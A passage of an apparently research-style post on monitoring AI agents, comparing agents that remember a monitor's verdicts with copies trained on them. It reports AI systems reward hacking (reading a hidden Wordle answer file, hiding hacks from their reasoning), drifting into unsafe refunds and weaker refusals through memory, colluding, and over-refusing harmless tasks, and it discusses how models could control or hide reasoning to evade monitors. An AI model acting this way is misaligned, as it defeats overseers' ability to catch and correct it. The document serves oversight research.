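Still, the combination suggests a better way to build a training substitute. A tester who wants an upper bound could let the model read the monitor's verdicts on its earlier attempts while it generates new ones for training, then remove that record before the final test. The model would use the record to search for strategies, and training would store what it found in the weights. This would reduce the risk that training never samples the strategies that matter.

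### Finding a shortcut once and using it again

Because those runs ended at the first success, they don't show what a model does after it has found something that works. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models keep playing after a success. They built text games with planted shortcuts, so that a program can tell whether a model has used one. Their memory experiment used Wordle, with the answer in a file that the model could find by looking through folders. Each run consisted of ten games, and the model could see a full record of the earlier ones. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did 20 runs. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never used the shortcut in this set-up.

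The three models often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is possible: the record now contained the location of the answer. All of a model's runs start from the same state, so a lasting difference between them has to come from the record. The experiment can't show whether the models reopened the file because they knew where it was or because they tend to copy their own earlier behavior.

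It also involved no monitor or penalty, and the standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, so some models may just have been curious. Curiosity probably isn't the only reason, though, because explicitly banning such shortcuts in separate single-game tests made them less common but didn't eliminate them.

Repetition can greatly change a monitor's results even when the model gets no better at finding shortcuts. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of finding a certain shortcut in any game, but one has memory and uses the shortcut in every game after finding it. Over ten games, the model without memory uses the shortcut in 10% of games on average, and the model with memory uses it in about 41%. If the monitor doesn't catch this shortcut, it misses about four times as many uses by the model with memory. Reinforcement learning can also make a model repeat a shortcut it has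 found, but this usually takes many updates, whereas these models needed only one entry in a record.

### Feedback that is wrong

A record of earlier results can also mislead a model. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a program, see one test that it fails, and revise it, for up to eight rounds. On 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both and a model that trusted the tests would have to break working code.

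All six models lost accuracy over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, though much of it looks more like misplaced trust than cheating. In most models, the commonest error was to conclude that the original reading of the problem had been wrong and to solve a different problem. (GPT-5 sorted the errors, and it agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 that they had sorted by hand.)

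The two commercial models responded differently to incorrect tests. GPT-5 tended to rewrite its program to fit the latest test, then change it back when a correct test arrived. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built one error on another, so its score kept falling, although its score rose steadily when all the tests were correct. A monitor's false alarms could also affect agents differently. A false alarm recorded in a notebook might spoil a single episode for one agent but leave another with a lasting wrong theory of what the monitor flags.

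Training changed how much the models relied on such feedback. After reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems, these errors rose in two small models, from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B and from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B. The trained models had more correct programs to spoil, but that can't explain most of the increase, because Qwen3's success rate on unaltered problems rose only from 47% to 57%. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong feedback to the training, the errors fell to 119 in R1-Distill and 85 in Qwen3. Qwen3 then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, possibly because it rejected correct feedback too often.

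A model's past training affects how it uses a notebook, so the trained copy and the notebook copy from the earlier example are less separate than they seem. A tester who measures how one model uses a record of verdicts can't assume that a successor trained with more reinforcement learning will use the same record the same way.

### How many attempts each route needs

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared learning by reflection with GRPO. Their method, GEPA, changes only the instructions in a model's prompt. It runs the current prompt on a few problems and collects the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. A language model reads this and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those problems, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts that later rewrites start from.

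The researchers tried both methods on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. GRPO always had 24,000 attempts.

| Task | Score before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
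| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA needed between 243 and 1,179 attempts, depending on the task, to match GRPO's best validation score. Most of those attempts only checked candidate prompts. On four of the tasks, GEPA had learned from between 6 and 179 attempts when it matched GRPO's score. A notebook of 50 verdicts is within that range.

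The comparison favors reflection in some ways. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench, so it was easy to match there. GEPA also had written feedback, while GRPO had only scores, so part of the difference comes from the information rather than from where the model stored it. GEPA could also test each lesson on validation problems before keeping it, but a deployed agent usually can't test its lessons against a monitor this way.

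An agent with a single notebook may be closer to a simpler version of the method that Agrawal and colleagues tested, which always revised the best prompt so far. This version tended to get stuck on its first good idea. It gained an average of 6 points over four of the tasks, while the full method gained 12.

Lessons written in words can also be used by a different model. GEPA developed prompts with Qwen3 8B, and the same prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months could give the agent's notes to each new model right away, but it would have to repeat the training against monitors each time, because what a model learns in its weights stays there.

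*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to GRPO. The model makes five attempts at each problem, as in a GRPO group, but then compares the successes with the failures in words and edits a list of lessons. Three passes through 100 mathematics problems, or 1,500 attempts, cost about $18. With the lessons in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus improved from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025 problems. The researchers compare this with a 32-billion-parameter model that reached 49.3% after weight training that cost about $10,000.

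That contrast says little about learning, because the DeepSeek model is far larger and was already well ahead before it had any lessons. The results for smaller models are more informative:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with stored lessons | 29.1 to 33.5 | 19.5 to 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with trained weights | 29.6 to 67.0 | 23.1 to 49.3 |

These are different models, but they are the same size and started from similar scores, and weight training improved the results several times as much. Stored lessons may also help only models that are capable enough to use them. On a set of 51 web search questions, QwQ-32B's success rate fell from 27.5% to 25.5% when it had stored lessons, a difference of only one question.

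The lessons were much less useful when the model couldn't compare attempts. With one attempt per problem instead of five, the DeepSeek model's gain on AIME 2025 fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. Deployed agents seldom make five attempts at the same task side by side, so their notes could easily be worse than these experiments suggest.

### What a model can infer from each

Speed is only part of the comparison, because a model may learn a fact but be unable to use it in a new way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The examples about monitors in this table are illustrations and were not in the study.

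| Inference | Example about a monitor | Facts in the prompt | Facts learned by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating a fact | "The monitor flagged the payment" means that the payment triggered the monitor | Good | Somewhat weaker |
| Reversing a relation | Going from "this action had that result" to naming the action behind a result | Nearly perfect for realistic facts, weaker for nonsense words | Near zero for isolated facts, but above chance when related facts point the same way |
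| Combining two facts | The monitor flags all payments over a limit, and this payment is over it | Much better | Above chance |
| Reasoning about a category from one fact | Predicting how the monitor treats a tool known only to be a kind of file editor | Weak | Weak |

The most striking result is that, on reversed questions, the fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had been correct answers in training, whatever the question was. A model trained on a monitor's verdicts might similarly learn what to do in familiar situations but be unable to answer a reversed question, such as what its caught attempts had in common.

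Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in small models that they trained from scratch on secret codes. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the written definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite the definition, and could use it correctly when it was in their input. Without it, they almost always failed to encode those symbols. When the researchers put a relevant document back in the input, along with some irrelevant ones, the models did well.

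Retrieval worked this well only for models that had practised learning from their input. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that gave this practice, models with the right document in view scored only about 6% on the unused code symbols and 12% on a test of reversals. Current commercial models have had a lot of this practice, so they probably have less difficulty than the small models did. This suggests that how a weaker model uses a notebook is a poor guide to how a stronger one would use it.

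Developers can narrow the gap by adding inferences to the training data. The Gemini researchers had a model read the facts, write out what followed from them, and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat the prompt on many of the tests. A tester could do the same with a monitor's verdicts, but would have to choose before training which kinds of inference to include, whereas an agent with the original record can draw inferences as it needs them.

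Training a model's weights can also make it worse at unrelated tasks. Cai and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model answered 31.9% of web-search questions correctly before it was trained on mathematics and 18.3% afterwards. A copy trained hard against a monitor might lose other skills in the same way, and the monitor would then face a less capable opponent than the agent it is meant for.

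### Few verdicts and many

When there are few verdicts, training probably understates how well a model that remembers its attempts would do. Training on fifty attempts may barely change the weights, but a model that reads them can form an explicit hypothesis, test it on the next attempt and record the result. The gap is likely to be larger for stronger models, since they gained most from reflection in the checklist task. It should also be larger on questions that never came up in training, because the fine-tuned models did worst on those.

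With thousands of attempts, the error is probably in the opposite direction, with training overstating what an agent could learn from memory. Few agents will collect that many verdicts on one kind of misbehaviour, and one that did would have to compress them into notes and lose much of the detail. Training can also build habits that affect every step the model takes, whereas an agent with notes has to recognise that an old entry is relevant, find it and apply it correctly. Competition mathematics seems to depend on many small habitual choices, which would explain why training the weights did better there both in GEPA's comparison and with the 32-billion-parameter models.

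Which error matters more depends on the monitor's misses. If they follow a rule that fits in one sentence, an agent might work it out from a few dozen entries, while a short training run could miss it entirely. If they follow a faint statistical pattern that is hard to put into words, a model trained on thousands of graded attempts might learn it, while an agent relying on notes might never do so. A tester rarely knows in advance which kind of misses a monitor has. When there are only a few dozen verdicts, the tester can run both the trained copy and a copy with the record in its prompt, then base the bound on whichever the monitor catches less often.

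## How accumulated memory changes an agent's behaviour

Premise 3, that a model trained on verdicts behaves like one that remembers them, covers more than knowledge of the monitor. The two models would also have to be equally inclined to misbehave. If an agent performs *N* tasks, attempts something forbidden in a share *a* of them, and the monitor catches a share *t* of those attempts, the expected number of uncaught attempts is

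*N* × *a* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose an agent makes an attempt on 1% of 1,000 tasks (*a*) and the monitor catches 90% of those attempts (*t*), so one gets through. If memory raises *a* to 10% and leaves *t* unchanged, ten get through. A training run that predicted *t* perfectly but put *a* at 1% would underestimate the number of uncaught attempts by a factor of ten.

Several groups have measured how an agent's inclinations drift as it gains experience. Most of that experience was ordinary work, with no monitor involved.

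### Self-training and memory in one study

Shao and colleagues studied both routes. To study changes to the weights, they used Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether its solutions are correct. They ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Every ten steps, they gave the models the harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test. The share of safe responses fell gradually, even though the training data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the share for one Absolute-Zero model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training.

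In the memory test, the refusal rate of the coding agent mentioned earlier fell from 99.4% to 54.4% on requests for malicious code. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successes. The memories may not account for the whole change, because the prompt also changed. Before the agent had memories, its prompt said only that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, the prompt also encouraged it to use its strategies and memories to complete the task. There was no comparison with a prompt of the same length that contained no memories. Adding a reminder to treat the memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, so the wording around a memory affects the agent's behaviour as well as the memory's content.

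In a second memory experiment, a customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B held 100 simulated conversations with customers played by another copy of the model. The agent saved the ratings it received and, every ten rounds, answered ten fixed test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

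Training may erode safety gradually while memory can destroy it suddenly, since a single entry in a record was also enough to change the models' behaviour in the Wordle experiment. But the two experiments don't establish this difference, because they used different models and tasks, and one measured compliance with harmful requests while the other measured inappropriate refunds. The training curves were also smoothed, which would make a sudden drop look gradual. The service agent was tested on only ten queries, so each changed answer moved its score by 10 points. With different customers, its score might have dropped sharply in round 20 or not at all.

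The refund problem also appears in newer models, though not in all of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the test on 11 models that are now about a year old. It used 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a prepared list of past actions and feedback. In the service cases, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers without these records and only unsafe answers with them. Nine other models gave unsafe answers 90% or 100% of the time with the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, with or without them.

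The results show how strongly a biased record can influence a model, but not how often agents collect such records by themselves. It is also hard to generalize about how memory affects inclinations, because the same records changed one model completely and had no measurable effect on another. Reminders were unreliable too. One reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in service, while two other models got worse in sales.

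### Harmless experience and unsafe actions

An agent can become less safe even if its memory contains no rewarded bad behaviour. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, such as navigating ordinary websites or moving objects around a simulated home, then tested them on harmful tasks. The agents used either a fixed memory of procedures prepared in advance or ReasoningBank, the system described earlier that keeps adding lessons. With the fixed memory, every model became less safe on all three tests, though by widely varying amounts. On one web test, unsafe behaviour rose by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

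Extra text in a prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so the researchers also ran a length-matched control. They removed the retrieved lessons and expanded the system instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table shows the share of harmful tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely. BrowserART is a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser.

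| Model | BrowserART: no experience | With experience | Equally long text | Household: no experience | With experience | Equally long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
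| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Taken individually, some of these differences could be due to chance. Claude's change on BrowserART, for instance, is only five tasks. But experience made all five models less safe on both tests, and equally long text mostly didn't. This is good evidence that the content of the lessons matters. However, the control wasn't entirely neutral, because GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and could add clarifications and constraints that might encourage caution. In the household test, two models were safer with the longer instructions than with the original ones. A control with irrelevant lessons in the same format would have been cleaner.

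Zhao and colleagues had annotators read cases in which the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The annotators usually attributed the change to what the researchers call execution bias, meaning that the lessons cover how to get things done but rarely when to stop. For example, a lesson about lighting a stove is useful for cooking but dangerous in some other household task. In a minority of cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task because its plan was malformed, and it now succeeded because the lessons had fixed its output format. These cases made up between 18% and 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe in the household test, depending on the model, and 17% or less on BrowserART. A monitor would have more to catch in these cases too, but they don't count as drift in the agent's inclinations because the agent became more competent rather than more willing to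 do harm.

The effect grew when the agent retrieved more lessons at once, even though each lesson was harmless. It also lasted through a run of more than 800 steps, in which Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on a web test rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The increase was small for so much experience, but the agent showed no sign of correcting itself.

Successful work can make an agent less careful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent keeps a lesson because it worked, which is evidence that the lesson is useful but not that the agent has permission to use it more widely. If the agent never stores the counterexamples, it can apply the lesson in situations where the assumptions behind it are false. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*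 (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. Accumulated memory and training may therefore shift a model's inclinations in the same general direction, though not necessarily equally far.

### Remembered refusals and failures

An agent's record of being caught would include failures as well as successes, so memories of stopping are more relevant here than memories of finishing tasks. Zhao and colleagues mixed lessons from 50 harmful tasks into the agents' ordinary experience. In one condition the agents remembered only refusing those tasks, in another they remembered only carrying them out, and in a third they remembered some of each.

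For GPT-4o on the web tasks, memories of carrying out harmful tasks made unsafe behaviour steadily more common. Memories of refusing largely prevented the increase, even when the agent had both kinds of memory. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing those too.

An agent that remembers being caught might over-generalise in the same way. A tester would see fewer attempts and could conclude that the monitor had deterred the agent, when the agent had become less willing to do anything that resembled the forbidden task. Training can have a similar effect, as in the programming experiments described earlier, where penalties from inaccurate monitors made models worse at honest work. A tester who compares memory with training should therefore also measure success at harmless tasks.

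Still, a refusal is the agent's own decision. When a monitor blocks an attempt, the agent's record shows that it decided to act and the monitor stopped it. From that, the agent could learn not to do such things, or to do them differently. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show which is more likely.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to a memory of failed attempts. Eight copies of a model played a game in which each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, it shrank by 20%, and everyone else's stayed the same. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. The researchers had trained some of the models not to collude, using DPO or GRPO, both described earlier.

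The effect of memory on collusion depended on whether the first attempts succeeded. When four colluders were enough, training lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but collusion rose again over three rounds as the agents saw it succeed. When success required six or all eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero.

This may not be a change of inclination. If collusion succeeds with probability *p*, it multiplies a colluder's capital on average by 1.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 only when *p* is above one half. An agent with unchanged preferences would therefore collude more after seeing others do it and less after seeing attempts fail. In the example Han and colleagues print, the agents are also choosing between sharing information and keeping it, so they may not have seen anything wrong with colluding.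 No monitor punished them, either. Even so, it is reasonable to expect that an agent will often give up on something if its first few attempts are caught, and carry on if they succeed.

Memory can make an agent safer when its content favours safety. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. On each model, between one and six fewer attacks succeeded than before. This is probably because the agents had been reading about security, the subject of 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts.

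### Trained preferences and remembered rewards

Developers usually train a model to behave well before giving it a memory, so it matters whether the trained preferences last. Han and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B could answer directly or pay more to use a coding tool, which made it more accurate on hard problems. They trained copies of the model to use the tool, then let them work through easy problems that didn't need it, with a record of the rewards in their prompts.

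After five rounds of easy problems, the GRPO copy's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained model's tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. The GRPO copy therefore lost what training had added and ended up slightly worse than the untrained model. The DPO copy also lost its advantage, though it still used the tool a little more often than the untrained model.

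The agents were right to skip the tool on the easy problems but applied that lesson too widely, which isn't misbehaviour. The experiment is still directly relevant to the training substitute, because a copy trained on a monitor's verdicts has trained preferences but no memory when the developer tests it. If the copy has become honest and the developer then releases it with a memory, remembering a few times when dishonesty was rewarded could undo some of that honesty. The original test would not reveal this.

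### Why a plain time trend misleads

Al-Tawaha and colleagues show that plotting how often an agent misbehaves over several months can be a misleading way to look for drift, because the agent's inputs may change too. They had agents answer 1,867 emails from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, in chronological order from January 2000 to August 2001. The company was heading for collapse, so emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised commitments, accumulated both for agents with memory and for an agent without any.

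Suppose that violations by an agent with memory rise from 6 to 18 per 100 emails, while those by an agent without memory rise from 5 to 15. Memory would then account for only 2 of the 12 additional violations, since the agent without memory also had 10 more. A change in a monitor's results could be misread in the same way. If the monitor catches fewer attempts in June than in January, the agent may have learned from experience, or its users may have started giving it different work.

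Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore separated the growth of the memory from changes in the tasks:

1. They reset the agent and replayed the first ℓ interactions to build its memory.
2. They froze a snapshot of that memory, so that the test itself could not add to it.
3. They gave the agent a fixed set of 40 test inputs, called probes, and generated each answer once with the snapshot and once with no memory.
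4. They repeated this every 200 interactions, always with the same probes.

They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the agent had retrieved. Write *U*ₐ(*x*, ℓ) = 1 when all three hold for memory system *a* and probe *x*, and 0 otherwise. The main measure is the average over the *n* probes:

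*q*ₐ(ℓ) = (1/*n*) Σ *U*ₐ(*x*, ℓ).

If 12 of 40 probes meet the conditions after 1,000 interactions, *q*ₐ(1,000) is 0.3. Because the probes never change, a rise in *q* can't come from harder inputs.

The researchers tested eight memory systems on the Enron emails and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. In most systems, *q* rose as the memory grew. On the artificial streams, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for systems that search widely through old material, but often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for one that keeps only recent messages. Summaries sometimes made things worse. One assistant summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

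They also shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then completely, to test whether order mattered. The upward trend mostly survived, although one system that arranges memories in a tree did much better after a complete shuffle. Accumulated content therefore seems to matter more than order. This may not hold for an agent testing a monitor's limits, because the monitor's early verdicts affect what the agent tries next, whereas the researchers chose all the emails in advance.

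The absolute values of *q* are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the probes for having caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen probes showed the same upward trend. The language model that judged the answers was also too strict. In a check of 855 pairs of answers, a human confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, and found none that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on ℓ and so can't create the trend. That is probably right for most of them, but one common error, treating a user's own data as somebody else's, could become more frequent as the memory fills with users' data.

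For monitoring, *q* is also limited because it counts only cases where memory makes an answer worse. An agent that remembers being caught might misbehave less, and *q* would not reflect this. A tester should record changes in both directions and count attempts separately from catches.

### Checking a memory before the agent acts

An agent can commit a violation caused by memory only if it has retrieved something that makes the violation possible, so a detector can look for such material before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a detector that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved text. It predicted 97.0% of violations for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar.

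It also raised many false alarms. Its reported F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alerts that are correct), were 0.692 and 0.573. These imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alerts were correct by the strict judge's standard. An operator could respond to an alert by having the agent answer again without memory, which takes little extra compute.

Testers could use the same idea to check whether an agent has retrieved earlier verdicts before it begins a task. That would help distinguish an agent that has stopped misbehaving because of its record from one that never looked at it. The check has no equivalent for behaviour learned in training, because a trained model doesn't retrieve anything a detector could read.

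The detector depends on harmful material being visible in the retrieved text, but an agent's behaviour can also drift as harmless notes accumulate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes about software work, none of them unsafe on its own. They then asked the agents to repeat tasks for which earlier notes described a procedure that exposed passwords. The agents exposed passwords more often as the unrelated notes accumulated, in all seven combinations of model and platform. The researchers suggest that the added notes diluted the agents' attention to safety or made handling passwords seem routine. The test had no length-matched control like Zhao and colleagues', so it is hard to say whether the content of the notes mattered or only their length.

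### What ordinary experience leaves out

None of the agents in these experiments remembered being caught by a monitor. Their records contained customer ratings, game results, their own refusals and a lot of ordinary work. The experiments therefore can't show whether remembering a monitor's verdicts would make an agent more cautious or more persistent, or whether training on the same verdicts would change its inclinations equally. That comparison would require a matched test between agents that remember the verdicts and agents trained on them.

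The training substitute leaves out the drift that comes from months of unrelated work, because the copy trained on verdicts is tested with an empty memory. Even if the copy gives a correct lower bound on the share of attempts the monitor catches, the estimated number of uncaught attempts could be too low, because the deployed agent may make more attempts than the copy. If ordinary experience raised attempts by the same proportion as it raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate on BrowserART, from 37% to 51%, uncaught attempts would rise by 38% with no change in the monitor's true positive rate.

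A tester could narrow this gap by giving the trained copy a typical agent's memory of ordinary work, without any verdicts, before the final test. Or the tester could use the trained copy only to estimate how well the monitor catches attempts, and use memory snapshots from real agents to estimate how often those agents make attempts. Multiplying the two estimates assumes that memory doesn't change which kinds of misbehaviour an agent attempts, which the refund experiments give some reason to doubt. The service agent acquired one particular bad habit, and no measurement showed it becoming more willing to do forbidden things in general. A monitor's success would therefore depend on how well it caught that habit.

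## Whether a model can act on what it knows about a monitor

An agent's notes may show that a monitor keeps flagging its written reasoning, but the agent can use this information only if it can reason differently and still complete the task. That ability depends on its weights, which notes don't change. Training on the monitor's verdicts changes them, so it can give the agent both the knowledge and the ability. If models have little control over their reasoning, premise 3 (that training and memory lead to the same behaviour) fails for monitors that read that reasoning, because the trained copy could do things that the notebook copy couldn't, however good its notes.

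Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) gives a simple example of knowledge without skill. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to solve an easy mathematics problem while reasoning in French. It recognised that it should reason in French but failed to. After a small amount of fine-tuning on instructions about reasoning, it succeeded.

The distinction probably matters less for monitors that see only actions. Models are fairly good at following instructions about what to do, so an agent whose notes rule out a command can usually avoid it.

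### How CoT-Control measures the skill

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers measured it with CoT-Control, a suite of over 13,000 tasks described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words that the problem would normally call for, or add a given word to every sentence. The model's score is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

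OpenAI tested 13 models, whose controllability scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Controllability rose only slightly when the researchers told models that someone was monitoring their reasoning.

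Even then, OpenAI's models were improving quickly. Nishimura-Gasparian gives scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Control may also have been more common in other companies' models. In an October forum comment, Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

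### What a prompt can add and what training can add

In the March experiments, the OpenAI researchers used software to search for prompts that would increase controllability. It found some that worked on the instructions used in the search, but they helped little with new types of instruction. A notebook also affects a model only through its prompt, so this result suggests that notes could improve a model's control in familiar cases without giving it a general skill. An agent's own notes might be better or worse than these prompts.

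Fine-tuning gave more general results. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open-weight models on 240 examples each, using instructions from a test suite other than CoT-Control, and the models' average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One type of instruction appeared in both suites in nearly the same form, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks the ability was already latent in the models, since so little training brought it out.

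These two results support the idea that weights can store a skill that text in a prompt can't, but the experiments used different models and instructions, so the comparison is rough. The 240 examples were also much more informative than a monitor's verdicts, because the researchers had edited the reasoning in each one to comply with the instruction. With only verdicts, a model has to come up with such reasoning itself. If it complies 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, compared with about 74% if it complies 15.4% of the time.

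However, training can work with variation already present in a model's reasoning, even if the model can't control that reasoning on request. Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the reward depended partly on the model's reasoning, as in the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of reward hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, that share stayed roughly constant.

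If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned at the start, about 61% of groups of eight hacks contain at least one unmentioned hack for training to reinforce. An agent with a notebook has to identify why its reasoning lowers its reward and be able to change that reasoning when asked, but training requires neither. This is the clearest reason to expect a trained copy to differ from a notebook copy when the model has poor control over its reasoning.

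### Control since March

Control has since grown a great deal in OpenAI's models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, a news report on the GPT-6 Astra system card, these were the scores for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Reasoning that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing texts of similar length is sensible because control falls as reasoning gets longer, so a model could otherwise score higher just by writing less. The figures aren't comparable with the overall scores from March, so they don't show whether control fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models have changed in the same direction. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier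 models at controlling its reasoning on request.

A model that scores 60.9% on short texts would still find long tasks difficult. If it had to control ten such stretches of reasoning in a row, and its successes were independent, it would manage all ten only 0.7% of the time. Real successes are probably not independent, since a model that complies at the start may well keep complying, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance of controlling every stretch could fall as a task gets longer.

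### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower control?

In March, OpenAI reported that controllability fell with more training. For example, the score of a small open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. But Pachocki and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Training on text generated by other models can also increase it.

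Both findings can be true, because they concern different models and different training. The March result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The November study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Rewarding correct mathematical answers does nothing to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about style. It also tends to lengthen the model's reasoning, which would lower the score by itself. Commercial training covers a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following instructions. That skill could carry over to the reasoning even if no reward targets the reasoning, as it did between the two test suites in Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by giving the same model both kinds of training.

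The disagreement matters for training against a monitor, which usually relies on reinforcement learning too. Training a small open-weight model on a monitor's verdicts might improve the model's control over whatever the monitor flags but weaken its control over everything else. The trained model would then not represent well an agent that can adapt its reasoning to a new monitor. Running CoT-Control before and after training would show whether this had happened.

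### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Control over written reasoning matters less if a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues therefore also measured this ability, and found that it improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, published similar findings in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student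 about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes.

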